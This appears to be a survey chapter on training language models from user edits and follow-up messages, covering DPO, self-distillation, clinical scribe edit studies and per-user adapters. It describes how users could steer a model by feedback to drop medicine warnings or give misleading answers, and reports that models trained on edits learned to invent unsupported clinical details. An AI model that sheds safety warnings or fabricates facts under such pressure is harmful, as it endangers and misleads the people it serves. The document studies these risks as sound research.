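The two versions also form a preference pair, in which the parent's version is chosen and the assistant's is rejected. The team uses the DPO loss on this pair, which trains the model to raise the probability of the 4 pm sentence relative to the 3 pm one. The loss doesn't require the chosen sentence to be ideal.

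The third signal is the cost itself. A separate model f learns to predict how much editing a response will need by minimizing

(f(x, y) − c)²

If f predicts 0.5 for the 3 pm sentence, its squared error is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write responses for which f predicts a low value, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. It minimizes the average of f(x, y) + β · log(π/π₀). The 0.2 doesn't show which words were wrong, so f has to learn this from many edits.

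Which signal is best depends on how users edit. The team's analysis compares each trained model with an ideal one, π⋆, which keeps expected editing low without moving too far from the original. Its main assumption is a "balance equation":

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π⋆(y′|x) / π⋆(y|x)

where q(y′|x, y) is the probability that a user who sees y will change it to y′. If the ideal model would write one sentence three times as often as another, users must change the worse sentence into the better one three times as often as they do the reverse. This leads to the Bradley–Terry model and so justifies the use of DPO. A second assumption is that, whatever the draft, users have at least some probability γ of turning it into the best possible response in a single edit.

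Supervised fine-tuning works well when γ is high. Each round of editing reduces the distance between the distribution of texts and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. If the original model's distance from the ideal is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the edited texts lie within 0.05 of the ideal. If γ is 0.1, they are guaranteed only to lie within 0.45. Collecting more edits doesn't remove the remaining distance, because the model learns to imitate edited texts that still fall short of the ideal.

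The bound for DPO has no such remainder. The number of edits DPO requires depends instead on coverage, which is how well the logged pairs represent the differences between the models that training might produce. Learning from cost doesn't require the balance equation, and it is most efficient when a simple function can predict the cost and the original model already writes good responses fairly often. However, the analysis of this third method relies on a cautious version of the cost model that is impractical to compute, and the team left it out of the experiments.

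No single signal always works best, so Misra and colleagues combined them in two ways. Early ensembling trains one model on the preference and supervised objectives together, with a factor λ weighting the supervised one. Late ensembling keeps several trained models and chooses among them while users are working. After trying each model once, it picks the one with the lowest score, which is the model's average edit cost so far minus a bonus that is larger for models it has tried less often.

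The experiments adapted the summary and email tasks from the CIPHER study. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them as the user. The team collected 20,000 edits of summaries and 10,000 of emails from each of two simulated users: a "strong" user, who applied every part of the hidden preference, and a "weak" user, who applied only some of it each time. The final test ran for 200 rounds and used only the strong user. The table shows the average edit cost per round.

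| Method | Summaries, strong edits | Summaries, weak edits | Emails, strong edits | Emails, weak edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensembling | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning nearly halved the amount of editing summaries needed when it learned from thorough edits, but achieved almost nothing with partial ones. DPO handled partial edits better than supervised fine-tuning in both tasks, but training with it on thorough edits of summaries gave worse results than no training. Models trained with DPO or early ensembling tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring how much editing each method's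 output needed.

Early ensembling was by far the best method for summaries, but it barely improved on the untrained model for emails with weak edits. Late ensembling was not the best method in any setting. Misra and colleagues recommend it for its worst-case performance, measured as a method's largest gap from the best method across settings. That gap was 0.159 for late ensembling and 0.161 for early ensembling, which is too close to separate them. The pattern was similar with a different simulated user at test time.

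### What real edits contain

Simulated users read every draft, edit for a reason the researchers gave them, and have no relevant information that the assistant lacks. Some of the best evidence about real edits comes from medicine, where many clinics now use "ambient scribes" that record a consultation and draft the clinical note. The clinician then edits the draft before it enters the patient's record.

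In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine made to 200 notes. They divided the edits into 713 units, each of which could fall into several categories. Of these units, 40% involved tests and procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses, while 12% involved terminology and 7% tone or expressed certainty. The simulated users in the earlier experiments edited almost entirely for style, so they are a poor model of these clinicians.

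The low figure for style may understate such edits, because the coding scheme had no category for changes to length or layout. The team noticed that clinicians often condensed and reorganized drafts. In the interviews reported in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians complained that drafts were wordy and read like transcripts.

Examples from Guo and colleagues also show that edit distance can be a poor measure of an edit's importance. One edit changes a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to "500 mg", a distance of 2 if each word is a token. Another, with a distance of 1, inserts "likely" before "due to", which turns a stated cause into a suspected one. A third adds the courtesy "It was a pleasure to see Ms." and the patient's name, for a distance of about 8. Training a model to minimize edit distance would therefore reward learning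 the courtesy more than getting the dose right. CIPHER's threshold has the same weakness, since it can exclude a one-word change as too small.

The bake-sale edit also combines a change of taste, removing "wonderful", with a factual correction, changing the time. None of the three training signals distinguishes between them. The corrected time may not even be useful for training. If the parent's request mentioned 4 pm, the assistant made an avoidable mistake. If the request gave no time, the assistant could not have known it, and training on the edited sentence would encourage it to make up a starting time for the next event.

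This second case is common in clinical notes, because clinicians add things they saw or heard outside the recording. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 edited notes from Abridge, a company that sells an ambient scribe. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that the model's input did not support. One of the researchers checked 20 of these notes and judged 80% to be true cases, which lowers the estimate to about 46% of all the notes. Because the check was so small, the true share could be well above or below that.

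The company's notes are confidential, so the team built a public substitute for its training experiments. Three small open models drafted summaries of hospital stays from older patient records. GPT-5.5 then simulated user edits by revising each draft to match the summary a clinician had originally written.

Fine-tuning on the edited summaries made the models' output more like the clinicians'. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a score for overlap in medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38. But its accuracy, rated from 1 to 5 against the patient's earlier notes, fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The model had learned to include the sort of detail clinicians add, whether or not the notes supported it. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, they found the summaries from models without fine-tuning better supported in eight cases.

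Jeong and colleagues fixed most of this by filtering the edits. GPT-5.5 divided each edited summary into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that reflect a single intention, and labeled each one. The team then reversed the unsupported edits and kept the rest. For the bake sale, this would mean restoring "3 pm" while leaving "wonderful" out. Models trained on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement, and the nurse practitioners judged their output at least as well supported as the untrained models' for nine of the ten patients. However, reversing an edit puts the assistant's original words back into the target, so if the assistant had invented the 3 pm starting time, the filter would not remove it.

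Separating general from personal edits was much harder. GPT-5.5's labels agreed with the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. When Jeong and colleagues also removed the edits labeled personal, two of the three models lost some of their gains in matching the clinicians' content, evidently because some of those edits had been useful to everyone.

A few users can also dominate a log of edits. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) grouped 207 clinicians by how they edited. The 175 moderate editors removed an average of 16.5 more everyday terms than they added, while the 28 heavy editors removed an average of 133 more. If everyone wrote the same number of notes, the heavy editors would account for more of the net removal than the moderate editors combined. A shared model trained on the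 log without correcting for this would shift towards the heavy editors' style.

Unedited drafts are the hardest to interpret. PRELUDE and the work by Misra and colleagues both give them no penalty, as though the user had read and approved the text. But a tired clinician may have signed a note after only a glance, and even careful readers miss errors. *For the record*, a review of research on voice-based documentation, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. If a draft leaves out an allergy and the clinician doesn't notice, the log records a perfect response with an edit distance of zero. With code, a provider can at least wait to see whether the text stays in the codebase, but nobody may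 look at a signed note again until the patient's next visit.

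## Learning from what users say next

A user may reply "Make it more formal" to a model's draft email instead of editing it. To train on that reply, developers can have a model write the more formal version and use it as a target. They can also use the reply to reassess the original draft word by word.

### Rewriting the response

Imitation learning from language feedback takes the first route. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe three steps, which developers repeat:

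1. A language model receives the request, the first response and the feedback, and writes several revised responses.
2. A language model picks the revision that incorporates the most feedback.
3. Fine-tuning makes that revision more probable given the request alone.

The third step makes the change last. The model could already write a formal email after a complaint, and training makes it more likely to write one without a complaint. On summarization, the team reached human-level performance by combining this method with ordinary comparisons of two outputs, which worked better than either alone. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) also fine-tuned models on revised responses.

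The method needs a model that can act on feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier version of the work, tested whether GPT-3 models of several sizes could remove up to three specific words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive words. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, had more than a negligible success rate. Today, models a twentieth of that size can revise whole responses.

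### Adding the user's history

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, combine follow-up messages with what a user has said in earlier conversations. A language model reads the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. This list, which the team calls a persona, is a form of personal memory, but here it also goes into the training data. The overall approach, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction, has two parts.

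**User-guided rewrites** apply when a user's follow-up message contains feedback. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, uses that feedback to revise its response. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revision over the original, with the persona included in the context. The revision prompt includes instructions to keep roughly the same length unless the user wanted more, and to follow safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise".

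**User-based rewards** are used for requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 responses to each request, and a reward model scores them based on the user's persona. If the persona says the user likes statistics, a response that includes them should score higher. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses then form a pair for DPO.

Jin and colleagues took conversations from WildChat and kept the users' messages, but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama because they did not want to train Llama on ChatGPT's text. A complaint about ChatGPT's draft may therefore not fit the Llama draft it now follows, which is partly why filtering matters so much. The team dropped rewrites that the reward model scored below the originals, as well as pairs that looked low in quality. With these filters, training on rewrites added 23.4 points on a test based on individual users. Without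 them, it added 2.5.

That test used 100 WildChat users who each had at least ten conversations. The team held out each user's last five conversations and had OpenAI's o3 judge whether the user would prefer the trained model's response or ChatGPT's original. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won and its score on AlpacaEval 2, which isn't tied to any particular user.

| Training | Held-out WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2 |
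|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewriting itself rather than from users' feedback. Rewriting without the feedback accounts for about 14 of the 19.5 points that user-guided rewrites gained on the WildChat users, and for nearly all of their gain on AlpacaEval. The feedback and the personas added about three to six points on the WildChat test and less than one on AlpacaEval. This fits the mixed results that Liu and colleagues got from training on rewritten responses. A user's comments seem to help most when the test measures what that kind of user wants.

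Adding the persona to the prompt at test time raised the first method's score from 52.0% to 54.9%. The responses matched the user's tastes better but followed the request slightly less well.

Ten people also compared responses, 50 each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of cases, and the model trained with rewards in 74.0%. They were judging on behalf of strangers, so their choices can't show whether the WildChat users would have agreed.

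Jin and colleagues also tested feedback that is easy to give. A simulated user pointed to the first wrong step in each of 10,000 flawed solutions to math problems, with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," but never supplied the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, with gains on science questions too. But the team compared the trained model only with the original, so it is unclear how much the comments contributed. The simulated user also relied on human annotations of each step, and real users are less reliable at finding the first mistake.

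### Rescoring the response already written

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out the rewriting. Their method is a form of self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, developers train one model to match the probabilities of another, usually a stronger one. In self-distillation the two are the same model, but one copy receives extra information. Here the extra information is the user's follow-up message:

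1. The model receives the context x and writes a response y.
2. The user replies with a message o.
3. The same model receives x again, now with o added and a note that this is a future message it should use as guidance. It doesn't write anything. It only computes how probable each token of y would now be.
4. Training makes a token of y more probable if the message raised its probability, and less probable if the message lowered it.

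The signal for the i-th token is

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The top of the fraction is the token's probability with the message, and the bottom is its probability without it.

Suppose the draft email opens with "Hey" and closes with "Regards", and the user replies "Make it more formal." The model gives "Hey" a probability of 0.30 without the user's message and 0.03 with it, so the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3. "Regards" rises from 0.20 to 0.50, which gives log 2.5, or about +0.9. The probability of the meeting time barely changes, so its signal is close to zero. Training then discourages the greeting, encourages the closing and leaves the meeting time alone, whereas a thumbs-down would have applied to all three.

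The same update has a second description. At each position, training reduces

KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

while holding the second distribution fixed. This pulls the model's ordinary predictions toward the ones it makes after seeing the message. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give the same update on average, provided that the model itself wrote the response.

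The method needs no reward model, and no classifier to find the messages that contain feedback. If the model writes an email and the user then asks "What is 27*4?", the question hardly changes the probability the model assigns to the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. The researchers illustrate this with a small set of example conversations, but in some of them a change of topic produced a slightly positive signal, as if the user mildly approved of the response. The earlier evidence on silent users shows that moving on often doesn't mean approval.

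The logarithm of a ratio has no lower limit, which can make training unstable. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a related method in which a judge model first condenses the user's reply into a short hint. They found that the hint changed some tokens' probabilities by extreme amounts, so they capped the signal. With their cap of 1 for personal assistants, the −2.3 for "Hey" would count as −1. In a separate experiment with a tool-using model, responses kept getting longer during training. By the end, half of them reached the length limit when the signal was uncapped, compared with a fifth when it was capped.

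The kind of information in the message also affects what the model learns. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to solve problems. The copy with extra information saw either a correct solution or a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt. The critique worked better by 5.27 points. A correct solution usually uses a different approach from the model's attempt, so it changes the probability of every token, even in steps that were already right. A user's comment like "The greeting is too casual" resembles a critique. A complete rewrite from the user is closer to a correct solution, and may make it harder for the model to learn which changes mattered.

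### Results on real conversations

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations in which the user sent at least one follow-up. These yielded about 50,000 records. The table shows four small models before and after training. IFEval tests whether responses follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The hard prompts come from Arena-Hard and cover mainly math and coding.

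| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard prompts fell. Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 on AlpacaEval when trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead of the WildFeedback data, but its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

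To check whether self-distillation works just by copying the logged responses, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them with plain supervised fine-tuning. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, which rules out that explanation. Some of the responses came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The researchers did not compare self-distillation with rewriting the responses, so the results don't show which works better.

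Kleine Buening and colleagues think that smaller models may interpret follow-up messages less reliably, which could explain the loss on hard prompts. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer another possible explanation in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They studied a model that reasons at length before answering. When they gave it the full solution to a math problem, words such as "wait" and "maybe" dropped from about 180 per response to 9. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of these confident, correct responses, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition, fell from 55% to 20%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without the solution lowered accuracy only to 51%. The confident style had depended on seeing the solution, which the model did not have in the test. Users' follow-up messages seldom contain a full solution, so any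 such effect on Qwen3-4B would presumably be weaker, and nobody has tested whether it occurs.

An independent comparison was less favorable to self-distillation. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 15,000 records from the dataset behind WildReward, which also comes from real WildChat conversations. Self-distillation lowered all four scores for both models. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B fell from 44.5 to 41.8 and Ministral 3 14B from 63.8 to 60.8. DPO on rewritten responses also lowered the scores, but by less.

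Unlike the first team, Li and colleagues trained an adapter, used data with more messages that had nothing useful to learn from, and were testing a rival method of their own. Noisy data probably doesn't fully explain the different results, because the first team saw a small gain on AlpacaEval even with random conversations. Until someone repeats the experiment, the safest conclusion is that self-distillation on raw follow-up messages can improve a model but does not do so reliably.

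Li and colleagues split each message into separate points and, in the first stage, train the model only on points that any valid answer to the request would have to satisfy. This includes factual corrections but excludes optional wishes, such as a request for a cooking analogy. They also add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With this stage alone, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 44.5 to 47.0, but it rose only to 44.6 when they included the optional wishes.

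### Adapting to one simulated user

The same procedure can fit a model to a single person by using only that person's messages as training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. The larger Qwen3-8B played the user and replied briefly to each summary. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in over 95% after 200.

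For comparison, the team also put a description of the user's tastes in the original model's prompt. The trained model was never given this description, but it performed as well as the prompted model and sometimes better.

In another run, the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 interactions, so that a user who had wanted short, casual text now wanted detailed, professional text. The model soon reversed its behavior too. They also trained Qwen3-8B on three compatible preferences, introduced one after another over 1,500 interactions. The simulated tastes included a dislike of emojis and of empty praise such as "Good question." The model largely kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

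In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B also acted as the judge, using the same description of the user that had guided its replies. It was instructed to judge style, tone and complexity and to ignore factual correctness. A 95% win rate therefore shows that the style changed as the simulated user wished, but a winning summary could still have gotten the story wrong.

Simulated users also give unusually good feedback. The prompt told them to comment only on how well each response matched their stated tastes. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific and something the assistant could act on. It judged 97.0% of the first feedback messages in a simulated log fully usable, against 50.4% in the real one. The gap remained when the team matched the two logs by type of task. A real user may need many more than 50 messages to teach the same preference, and may give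 up before then.

Other teams have reproduced the basic result with different simulated users. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models by self-distillation over 250 interactions each. On average, the trained models beat the originals in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons. But the researchers object that nobody can see which preferences a model has absorbed from the raw conversation, or whether those preferences will carry over to new requests.

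The proposed remedy is to have the model write down its guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. The model periodically compares guesses from different parts of the history, merging those that agree and revising those that conflict. Both copies of the model then see the current list during self-distillation. When the model also kept summaries of the conversations, the win rates rose to between 88.2% and 92.1%. The gain is modest, but the method also produces a list that a developer can inspect and correct. CIPHER's written preferences allow the same thing without changing the model's weights.

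Wang and colleagues compared training and stored notes more directly. They simulated a student who wanted homework that did not look written by AI, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. They counted the sessions needed before the AI's first response satisfied the user three times in a row. The table gives the averages over the three users.

| Method | One model per user | One model for all three |
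|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation from hints | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Reward for each response, from the user's reply | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Both combined | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Mem0, a personal memory system | 15.1 | 14.5 |

Self-distillation alone was the slowest method. Wang and colleagues point out that many replies contain no usable hint, while almost any reply can produce a positive or negative score. With one model per user, even the combined method was no faster than the memory system, though it avoids the longer prompts that stored notes require. The preferences in this experiment were easy to state in a sentence, which suits a memory system, so the result might differ for preferences that are hard to put into words.

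### Whether the method maximizes a hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect self-distillation to help users. They suppose that a user has a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how good a response is to that person. Under certain assumptions, they derive

average of log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where the average is over the follow-up messages the user might send. The left side is the training signal for a whole response. The equation seems to say that making it larger also makes the user better off, apart from a correction term, Z.

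The derivation needs three assumptions:

- Users choose their next message according to how much it benefits them. The probability of message o after response y is proportional to p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)), where p(o | x) describes what the user would typically say and r(x, y, o) is the reward from continuing the conversation with o.
- The reward of a response is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages that the user might send after it.
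- The model treats the message as evidence in exactly the way that Bayes' rule prescribes, so that π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).

The team calls this model of users and language models highly stylized, and notes that language models do not literally follow Bayes' rule. But even if all three assumptions hold, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Z depends on the response. In the derivation of DPO, the leftover term depends only on the context, so it cancels when one compares two responses, but here it does not. Suppose one response is worth 5 to the user and another is worth 1, whatever the user says next. Then log Z is 5 for the first and 1 for the second, and the right side of the equation is zero for both, so the signal would not favor the better response.

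The third assumption also conflicts with how the method works in practice. A user is more likely to say "Make it more formal" after a casual email than after a formal one. By Bayes' rule, this request should raise the probability that the email was casual, so a casual word like "Hey" should get a positive signal. The actual signal is negative because the prompt presents the message as guidance for a better answer, not as evidence of which answer the user received. The case for self-distillation therefore depends on the experiments, and the derivation adds little.

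A method that did maximize the user's hidden reward would still be unsafe if the user wanted something harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages can reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking responses, and that a user could deliberately steer a model toward such responses over many conversations. They write that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals." If a user replies "Leave out the warning" to a note about two dangerous medicines, the model gives the warning's words a lower probability in hindsight, and training makes it less likely to produce them in future, by the same calculation as for "Hey".

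The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the follow-up message, so that the model interprets a request using those principles. Jin and colleagues put a similar instruction in their rewriting prompt. Neither team reports testing whether such an instruction still works when a user tries to get around it.

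## Whose behavior a correction changes

When a user deletes the greeting from a draft email, the model may also change how it drafts other people's emails, depending on where the provider stores the correction. The provider can store it in a personal memory, an adapter for that user, an adapter for a group such as a company or school, or the shared model.

### Four places to store a correction

A personal memory holds text, such as the preference descriptions that CIPHER writes, and the assistant can use it on the next request. An adapter changes nothing until the provider has trained it, perhaps overnight as in Kongsilp's system. A group adapter works the same way but learns from and serves all the group's members. The shared model changes for everyone when the provider releases a new version.

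*SPRInG* (2026) gives each user an adapter of about 6.2 MB and a store of past text of about 0.3 MB, though other designs use adapters more than twice as large. The text takes more computation at the time of use, because the model has to read the relevant parts again with each request.

| | Personal memory | Per-user adapter | Group adapter | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider writes | Notes or past examples, as text | A small set of weights | A small set of weights | Some or all of the model's weights |
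| When it takes effect | At the next request | After the next training run | After the next training run | At the next release |
| Storage per user | About 0.3 MB | About 6 to 14 MB | One adapter, divided among the members | None |
| Can the user read it? | Yes, if the provider shows it | No | No | No |
| Can the user delete it? | Yes, note by note | Only as a whole, unless the provider retrains it | No | No |
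| Who else it affects | Nobody | Nobody | The other members | Every user |

The answers on deletion cover only what is technically easy, and the law may add further rights. The next table shows what happens to the newsletter date, the email greeting and the medicine warning in each of the four places.

| Correction | Personal memory | Per-user adapter | Group adapter | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
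| 1968 changed to 1969 | Right for this user, still wrong for everyone else | The same, if one example is enough to teach it | Right for the whole school | Right for everyone |
| Greeting deleted | This user's emails lose their greetings | The same, perhaps even in letters to strangers | Colleagues' emails lose them too | Everyone's emails lose them |
| Medicine warning deleted | Depends on how the note is worded | The next warning may disappear as well | Colleagues may miss warnings | People who have never heard of the danger miss warnings |

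The date belongs in the shared model, and the greeting in the user's own memory or adapter. For the warning, a memory has an advantage over an adapter because it can record a reason. A note that the user has discussed these two medicines with a doctor removes only this warning, while a note that the user dislikes warnings removes others too. The user can read the note and fix it, but nobody can tell from an adapter's weights which of the two lessons it has learned.

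### Keeping a memory up to date

A memory also has to keep up with a user whose tastes change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe a method developed at Meta for agents, AI systems that take actions such as buying a product. It has three steps:

1. **Ask.** The agent searches the user's notes for anything relevant to the request. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks the user a question and saves the answer.
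2. **Act.** The agent chooses an action based on the request, the notes and any answer it has received.
3. **Update.** If the user objects to the result, a language model decides whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping. It then rewrites the most similar existing note or, if none is similar enough, adds a new one.

The system keeps each user's notes separate. In the paper's example, an agent asks a user named Kate what she likes to drink, and she says Coke. One day when she is sleepy, the agent brings her Coke because nothing in its notes suggests she would want anything else. It learns that she prefers tea when she is sleepy only after she complains.

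Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose a user makes T requests, of which a fraction γ are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. Before each ambiguous request, the agent can ask k questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities evenly into m groups. The expected number of mistakes is then at most proportional to

K + γT / mᵏ

With 1,000 requests, a fifth of them ambiguous, five changes of preference, and two questions with four possible answers each, the number of mistakes comes to 5 + 200/16, or 17.5. Without the questions, the second term would be 200. Without corrections, the agent could keep repeating the same mistake after each change. The proof assumes that the user objects to the first mistake after every change and that one objection is enough, so users who stay silent would see more mistakes.

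The team tested the method with simulated users in two settings. In one, a household robot had to fetch or put away the right object for each of 40 users. In the other, an agent shopped for 20 users and had to pick one of three products or none. The agents first learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The team then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and tested them again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agents completed correctly.

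| Method | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household setting, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Once it had saved a confident note, it detected no ambiguity and stopped asking, so it never learned that the note was out of date. Corrections account for most of the benefit. Adding questions to corrections raised the test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points, although it spared users many mistakes while the agent was learning.

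The simulated users made learning easier than it would be in practice. After a wrong purchase, for example, a program told the agent exactly which feature of the product was unacceptable.

### What an adapter adds

*PLUME* (2026) describes the standard way to build a per-user adapter. Developers first train one adapter on everyone's data for a task, then freeze it and train a second, private adapter on one user's history. *PLUME* warns that the second adapter often overfits, memorizing a short or uneven history instead of learning what it has in common with the user's next request. *Small Is Enough* (2026) applies the idea to editing by training an adapter to turn an AI-edited version of a text back into the user's own. Only the words the user wrote count towards the training loss.

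In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared private adapters with a form of memory that retrieves relevant parts of the user's history and adds them to the prompt. They used six tasks from LaMP, a standard test of personalization, with about 100 users for most of them. In the last three rows of the table, the score measures how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote.

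| Task | One model for everyone | Retrieved history | Private adapter | Shared parts plus eight numbers per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| News categories (accuracy) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (average error, in stars) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| News headlines (overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Titles of research papers (overlap) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
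| Rewritten tweets (overlap) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

The private adapter beat retrieved history on five of the six tasks, though only narrowly on tweets. The first column roughly shows what a group adapter can offer when its members' tastes differ. But the histories contain things people had written or rated, not corrections, so the experiment measures how well each method imitates a person, not how quickly it learns from a complaint. It also used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and newer models may make better use of examples in the prompt.

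Each private adapter in this comparison contains 4.19 million numbers, and the adapters for 1,024 users take up 8.60 GB. *User as Engram* (2026) puts the total for a million users at 14.2 TB. Training a million adapters and loading the right one for each request is a greater burden than storing them, since a large company can easily afford the disks.

Several designs reduce this burden. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) stores about 32,000 numbers per user instead of 4.2 million and roughly halves the training time. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) generates a user's adapter with a separate network instead of training the adapter.

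Sui and colleagues go furthest. Their system, LINEUP, learns 32 small sets of shared weights from one group of users. For each request from a new user, it selects and blends four of these sets based on the user's history and the request. It trains only eight settings for that user, which take up 16 bytes, not counting the history that the system also needs. Including the shared weights, LINEUP needs about 151 MB for 1,024 users, and it had the best average score on all six tasks.

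Such a small amount of private data is enough because much of a private adapter isn't specific to its user. Sui and colleagues took the 32 directions (0.8% of those possible) in which one group's adapters changed the model most. These directions captured 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions. In LINEUP, the people whose histories trained the shared weights therefore influence everyone who joins later, while a new user's corrections change only that user's eight numbers.

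Adapters are better at capturing how someone writes than what is true about them. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) tested both with Qwen3-4B. Training an adapter on an author's stories made each token of that author's later text about 60% more probable on average, while retrieving passages from the stories made each token only about 6% more probable.

Deng then asked both systems about the lives of 50 simulated users. When the history didn't contain the answer, 99% of the retrieval system's responses acknowledged this, compared with only 9% of the adapter's. The rest of the adapter's answers were made up. Giving the adapter the retrieval system's instruction to acknowledge missing information raised its rate to 53%. The adapter did recall more of the facts that were in the history. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter lost its advantage in style and still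 tended to produce made-up facts.

This difference matters for the medicine warning. An adapter can learn a style preference, such as a dislike of greetings. But whether the user has talked to a doctor about two particular medicines is a fact, and an assistant that relies on an adapter to remember it may invent the conversation.

A user's adapter also affects everything the model writes for that user, including text unrelated to the corrections. According to *User as Engram*, per-user adapters left 85% of users worse off when the underlying model had only been pretrained on text. With four models trained to follow instructions, the figure was between 0% and 20%.

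### Whether systems improve as feedback accumulates

Most of these tests measure whether a system has learned one person's tastes. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether feedback on past tasks makes a system better at new ones. It draws on 11 public datasets, including legal questions, research ideas and creative writing. A language model plays the user and comments on each system's answers to the training tasks. The system can store these comments before it faces different tasks.

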